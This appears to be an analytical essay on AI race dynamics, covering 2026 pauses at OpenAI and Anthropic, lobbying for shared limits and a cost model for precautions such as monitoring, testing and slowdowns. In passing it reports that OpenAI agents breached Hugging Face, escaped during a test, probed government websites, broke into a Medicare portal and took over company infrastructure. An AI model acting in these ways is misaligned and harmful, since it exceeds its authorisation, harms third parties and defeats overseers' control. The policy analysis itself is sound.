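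Two critics doubt that such calculations explain what governments do. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, argued that it plays down differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on a legal blog, objects that national totals are a poor guide to policy, which does not always follow the country's overall interest. Britain's defence of ICI supports this objection. But the calculation did matter in America, where a study by the president's economic advisers helped to settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration in favour of strong controls.

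Like ozone depletion, AI could do great harm to a state's own citizens, and as with climate change, restraint might be expensive. But a state that holds back on AI also has to worry that a state that doesn't will dominate it, which is not a concern for countries that stop using CFCs or cut their emissions.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its rewritten safety policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition matches the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer's lead limits how safe it can be.

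Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both held back several times that year without waiting for their competitors. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal blog post, quotes the remark.

OpenAI's first pause came after its own agents breached Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks for one kind of training. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

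OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in the Norwegian technology magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reported that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology advanced. The company resumed training in October with internet access blocked. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had set its own agents to look for weaknesses in its training environment, and that they found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

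OpenAI also dropped the release of a finished model. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, weeks after the planned October launch, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

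OpenAI faced an immediate danger because its agents had taken over part of its computing infrastructure, exposing the company to investigations and lost business. It gave up weeks of training and part of a product launch. Its competitors kept going, and Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an accident. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported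 that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to making them safer, and that more than 100 others would follow.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

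The delay probably set Anthropic back less than that, because its smaller-scale research continued. The company is also speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress over the 26 weeks as it made in 40 weeks the year before.

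### Testing the prediction about lobbying

Matthew Barnett judges whether companies are trapped in a race by whether they lobby for limits on everyone while moving as fast as they can themselves. As of May 2025, he knew of no such lobbying.

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signatories did not represent their companies, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House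 officials about the need to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. But limits on the pace of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries, with government help in some cases because of legal obstacles, and then with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead, which comes close to describing a prisoner's dilemma in which Anthropic is a player.

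OpenAI's leaders have since made their own proposals. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One measure he proposed was how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, which tends to improve as models become more capable. Exame pointed out that companies test their models on different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

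The first half of Barnett's test has gone against him, at least for two of the leading companies. The second half has not, because the companies did not simply race in the meantime. Anthropic's new rule for using its own models shows how both results can be true. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, Tech Trenches reported. Anthropic thus appears to consider a short wait in its own interest, and a longer one only if its competitors must also wait.

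The companies have not asked for a halt and probably do not want one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant party, and suspected that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is in a deadlock over a halt, where no promise from competitors would persuade it to stop, and in something like a prisoner's dilemma over the pace. Barnett's view that companies mostly think the benefits outweigh the risks would then be right about halting but wrong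 about slowing down.

### Reputation and market position

Companies may also ask for limits because they stand to gain financially. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced its delay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that xAI, whose owner Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's warning, had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster.

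Tech Trenches is sceptical, noting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can verify the new one, and that the company's products went on sale as usual. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, in the prospectus it filed in October. After the share sale, the same delay was presented as proof of leadership on safety.

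Some of this supports Anthropic, as the post partly concedes. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic also warned investors that safety work might slow it down relative to competitors and cost it revenue, so it did not expect the delay to be free. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded caution.

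According to Mowshowitz, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei had presented granting that access as a step a company could take alone.

The ozone case shows how much a commercial motive can matter. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, at first dismissed the danger as speculation and lobbied against the toughest rules. It supported an international freeze in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. Sunstein thinks DuPont probably cared about its public image and also saw a chance to sell new products in which it had an advantage over foreign competitors. European officials suspected this commercial motive at the time, but the limits DuPont supported were still good for the world.

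DuPont's example weakens Barnett's test, because a company may lobby for shared limits either because it is trapped in a race or because it expects the limits to hurt its competitors more. Anthropic could gain in the same way, because its safety teams are already large and rules that require audits and evaluators would cost a less prepared company more. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and stronger protection against the copying of American models. These measures would slow Chinese developers more than American ones.

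A company's actions before any rule exists are better evidence of its motives than the rules it asks for. If Anthropic only wanted to burden its competitors, it would have had no reason to give up part of its own lead. But its six-week delay also helps make the case for a law, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. If its safety work falls short, whether it extends the delay in January would help distinguish caution from a wish to burden competitors, because the publicity will be over by then but most of the competitive disadvantage will remain.

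### From companies to states

These pauses are only indirect evidence about governments, because companies face different pressures. After an accident, a company can lose customers and may face lawsuits and investigations at home. The Australian government could question OpenAI about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but a state whose own AI caused such damage abroad would be accountable mostly to other states, and could refuse to answer their questions.

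A company that wants its competitors to slow down can ask its government for a law that binds them all. Amodei argued in November that only law could make everyone comply. No authority stands above the United States and China, so if either wanted the other to slow down, it would have to rely on treaties, informal understandings or its rival's good sense.

A pause by one company hardly slows the country's AI development, but if the government held back every AI company, the economic damage would reach far beyond the industry. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

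Yet companies also influence what states do. Britain resisted limits on CFCs while ICI opposed them, and changed its position when ICI saw a market for substitutes. The American government found it easier to support the Montreal Protocol because industry did not seriously oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic have now told Washington that AI development is moving too fast, which removes one of the usual arguments against limits. The government has shown little interest in limits so far, and other companies may lobby against them.

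In 2026, AI developers that know their own systems well considered them dangerous enough to give up weeks of work without any promise from competitors. This is only limited evidence about states, because a government might not give up months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, America would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei thinks it has over China, or less if Chinese developers rely on copying American models. It could probably do that once or twice, but not before every new generation of models unless China slowed down as well.

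## Which precautions a state can take alone and which need a rival's promise

Some precautions are worth taking whatever a government's rival does, because the danger they remove outweighs the lead the government loses, while others are worth taking only if the rival takes them too. Similarly, Anthropic accepts a short wait alone but wants a law for a longer one.

The RAND model can be used to calculate how much a state loses when a precaution reduces its lead. With the illustrative values used earlier, the first country to develop AGI gets 10 and the second gets 2, so each percentage point off a state's chance of being first lowers its expected payoff by 0.08. A precaution that lowers the chance from 50% to 48% reduces the expected payoff by 0.16, and one that lowers it to 30% reduces the payoff by 1.6.

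In the original model by Abraham and colleagues, one country's care achieves nothing if its rival is hasty. If instead a precaution reduces the danger from the state's own system whatever the rival does, and a disaster is a loss of 100 on the same scale, then removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1. A state should then take the less burdensome precaution alone if it removes more than 0.16 points of risk, and the more burdensome one only if it removes more than 1.6 points.

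The table estimates what a state would give up by taking each of six precautions if it starts level with a rival that takes none of them. The probabilities are guesses, meant only to show the method.

| Precaution | Chance of being first | Cost | Risk it must remove (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of models | 50% | 0 | any |
| Monitoring AI systems at work | 49% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
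| Testing before internal use | 48% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Staged deployment | 45% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slower training | 30% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Full halt | 0% | 4 | 4 |

A state may give up nothing by securing its models, because stopping its rival from copying them also protects its lead. The same defences make it harder for an AI to escape by copying itself to outside computers.

Monitoring takes money and computing power more than time. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, and closer monitoring might have caught it within days. Developers have to test a model before using it internally, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had not been released. But those agents escaped during a test, so testing is a precaution only if the test environment is secure.

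Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users before everyone else. It protects the public from misuse and unexpected behaviour, but does little about a system that could escape from the laboratory. Slowing or halting training can remove far more danger, but the state has to give up much more.

Security, monitoring and testing also weaken the case for more drastic precautions, such as a halt. A state whose system has a 10% chance of disaster would do better to halt than to carry on with no precautions, because halting would gain it 10 and lose it 4. If those measures cut the risk to 3%, the gain from halting would fall to 3 and a halt would no longer be worthwhile.

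All these thresholds rise if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, because a precaution then helps only when the state finishes first. If the two states' systems start out equally risky, testing has to remove 0.33 points of risk and slower training 5.3. A full halt removes no danger, since the rival's equally risky system is then certain to come first. Lowering the assumed harm of a disaster from 100 to 20 makes each figure in the last column five times as large.

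### Using up a lead or leaving the race

A state that is well ahead loses less from the same delay. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down or stopping even though others will overtake.

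He gives several reasons a developer might drop out. It may think the risks of going on are too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if another developer will. It may hope to ease the pressure on others, or want to follow the policy it thinks everyone in its position should follow. A state that drops out can still do safety research and give the results away, with more people free to do it.

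A state can use a lead to slow down, or drop out of the race, without anyone else slowing down and without a powerful body to enforce it. But it can use a lead this way only for as long as the lead lasts, and a state that drops out still faces the danger from those that carry on. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint by single actors can easily fall short. He is fairly hopeful that national laws could restrain the companies within one country, but much less sure about rival states.

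### What a joint slowdown would require

Suppose that slower training removes one percentage point of risk from a state's system, and that a disaster in either state's system would hurt both. A state that slows down alone gains 1 in safety but loses 1.6 in lead, a net loss of 0.6. Its rival gains 2.6, because it faces less danger and is more likely to win. If both slow down, their relative positions stay the same and each gains 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise that each side can check is worth having.

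The closer AGI is, the faster each side has to detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues analyse a grim trigger strategy, in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. With the payoffs above, and leaving out income earned along the way, a country that cheats gets 2.6 if AGI arrives before its rival notices and nothing if the rival notices first. A country that keeps its promise gets 2. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is above 77%.

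If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country would have to cheat for 14 rounds without detection. At 30%, it would have to cheat for only five. Inspections that are fast enough now could therefore become too slow as the technology advances. In practice, inspectors would need to be faster than these figures suggest, because a country caught cheating would keep the progress it had made.

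Carlsmith thinks inspectors could check computing power reasonably well, because a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and large data centres need a lot of electricity and construction. Chips could report their location, and inspectors could visit the data centres.

Research into better algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would do so in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if most of the world's researchers stopped, but AI that does research could speed it up. He concludes that limits on computing power could hold for at least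 a few years, though probably not for decades, and would have to tighten over time.

If two states could check each other's chips but not their research, they might keep racing on algorithms, each working in secret because it expected the other to. To be confident that neither was doing secret research, they would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

Carlsmith sees another difficulty in deciding when development can resume. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case and approve its next model without passing its secrets to competitors. No neutral body plays that role between America and China. If American engineers had to explain their methods to an international panel with Chinese members, the US government would expect the Chinese government to learn them. A total ban avoids this problem, but he thinks it would be harder to sustain, and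 it makes no provision for the safety research it is meant to allow time for.

### What a joint slowdown would cost

When two states slow down together, neither falls behind the other, but both wait longer for the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance that an average person dies at about 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He expects safety research to lower the risk by that much per year of delay for at least a few years.

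Whether a state should prolong a halt depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it is. If a state estimates the risk at 30% but sees no progress on safety, it has little reason to keep waiting unless it is willing to give up the technology altogether. A state that estimates a 5% risk, falling by a percentage point a year, should probably wait. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of restraint who would keep a pause in place until somebody proves that AI is safe.

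He worries most that enforcing restraint would concentrate power. An international project that absorbed all its competitors, or one state strong enough to stop all the others, could itself become a danger. He also worries that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, either because only democracies obeyed the rules or because the rules gave others time and information to catch up. He thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this. He still supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, but accepts that further evidence could show that the costs outweigh the benefits, even if a considerable risk of losing control remains.

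His objections are strongest against a long halt enforced by an international body. They hardly apply to security, monitoring and testing, which a state can organise on its own.

### Sharing accidents and safety knowledge

A state can on its own reduce the danger from its AI, but it needs some contact with its rival to reduce the danger from the rival's. For example, the two states can share incident reports. Suppose a dangerous kind of behaviour appears on average once in every 1,000 large tests. A state that runs 500 tests has a 39% chance of seeing it. If two states each run 500 and share what they find, each has a 63% chance of learning about it. Neither has to slow down to do this, though each may hesitate to reveal its failures.

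Passing on methods of control can help more. The precedent usually cited is America's sharing of coded nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that whether the United States helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer depended on the technology as well as the politics. A government can pass on the basic idea of a lock without revealing much, but more complicated systems require experts to teach each other the details, which takes trust.

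Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing an American method could improve Chinese models as well as make them safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures. It adds that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later.

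Some of that contact continues despite political disputes. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, even though competition between their governments had derailed official work on it.

Sharing safety knowledge can also lead a cautious rival to start building. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that the state itself is holding back. Suppose also that its help would cut the rival's risk of disaster from 15% to 8%. If the rival was going to build anyway, the help lowers the state's expected loss from 2.2W to about 1.6W. But if only fear of disaster was holding the rival back, 8% is low enough for it to start building, and the state's expected loss rises from zero to about 1.6W. This problem did not arise with the nuclear locks, because the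 Soviet Union already had its weapons. A state should therefore be more willing to share methods of control with a rival that is already racing than with one that is holding back out of fear.

### Treaties that ask for little

Governments may be tempted to sign agreements on precautions they would take anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom criticised such agreements in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without facing any punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors replied that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper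 agreements need stronger enforcement.

The same is true of the precautions in the table. If testing removes half a point of risk, each state gains 0.5 and loses 0.16 by testing, so a treaty that requires it needs no penalty. A treaty that requires slower training needs a penalty above 0.6 if the slowdown removes one point. If other precautions have already cut each state's risk to 2%, each state gains 2 and loses 4 by halting completely, so a treaty that requires a full halt needs a penalty above 2. Perfect compliance with a testing treaty would therefore be little evidence that the same two states would keep a promise to halt.

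This is a good reason not to count signatures as progress, but a shallow agreement can still be useful. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required little, but it set up a system for the superpowers to warn each other. Governments can also strengthen an agreement later, as they did when they tightened the Montreal Protocol into a phase-out of CFCs.

### Whether acting first reassures a rival

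In the example of slower training, a state that slows down first raises its rival's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If the rival then slows down too, its chance returns to 50% and it loses 1.6, the same amount it would have lost by slowing down first. So the state's move can only change what the rival expects, not how much the rival loses by slowing down.

Expectations about the other side are decisive if each state would hold back as long as the other did. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will race can then cause the race it fears, and he thinks cooperation becomes more likely as each side signals more credibly that it will do its part. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival will take advantage of the state's delay unless it expects the state to speed up again if the rival doesn't slow down too.

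A state that cannot tell whether its rival would match a slowdown can treat slowing down as a bet. It gains 2 if the rival matches and loses 0.6 if not, so the bet is worth making if the chance of a match is above 23%. The state would lose less than 0.6 in a short trial, because it could resume its old pace once it saw that the rival had not followed.

Rivals sometimes follow a state or company that takes a precaution alone, and sometimes don't. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of access for outside evaluators, but competitors carried on when either company paused. Europe was slow to follow America on CFC sprays, and the Soviet Union did not follow it on biological weapons, though America's restraint was still worthwhile. Free-riding hurts a state much more if it took a precaution only in the hope that its rival would follow.

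*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall et al.) argues that the United States should work on safety both alone and with others, and that research done by one country is likely to help the rest. In an AI race, the least cautious state may decide the outcome for everyone, but a state that learns how to control advanced AI can publish the solution, and the others are likely to adopt it. Sharing it would also show that the state wants to avoid a race. The paper argues that joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI's capabilities fail, and suggests starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety.

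A rival is most likely to adopt a method that barely slows it down. If a method gave the safety benefits of slower training but lowered a state's chance of being first only to 48%, each state would have reason to use it without a promise from the other. Research that reduces how much precautions slow a state down can therefore partly replace a treaty, and a state can fund that research alone.
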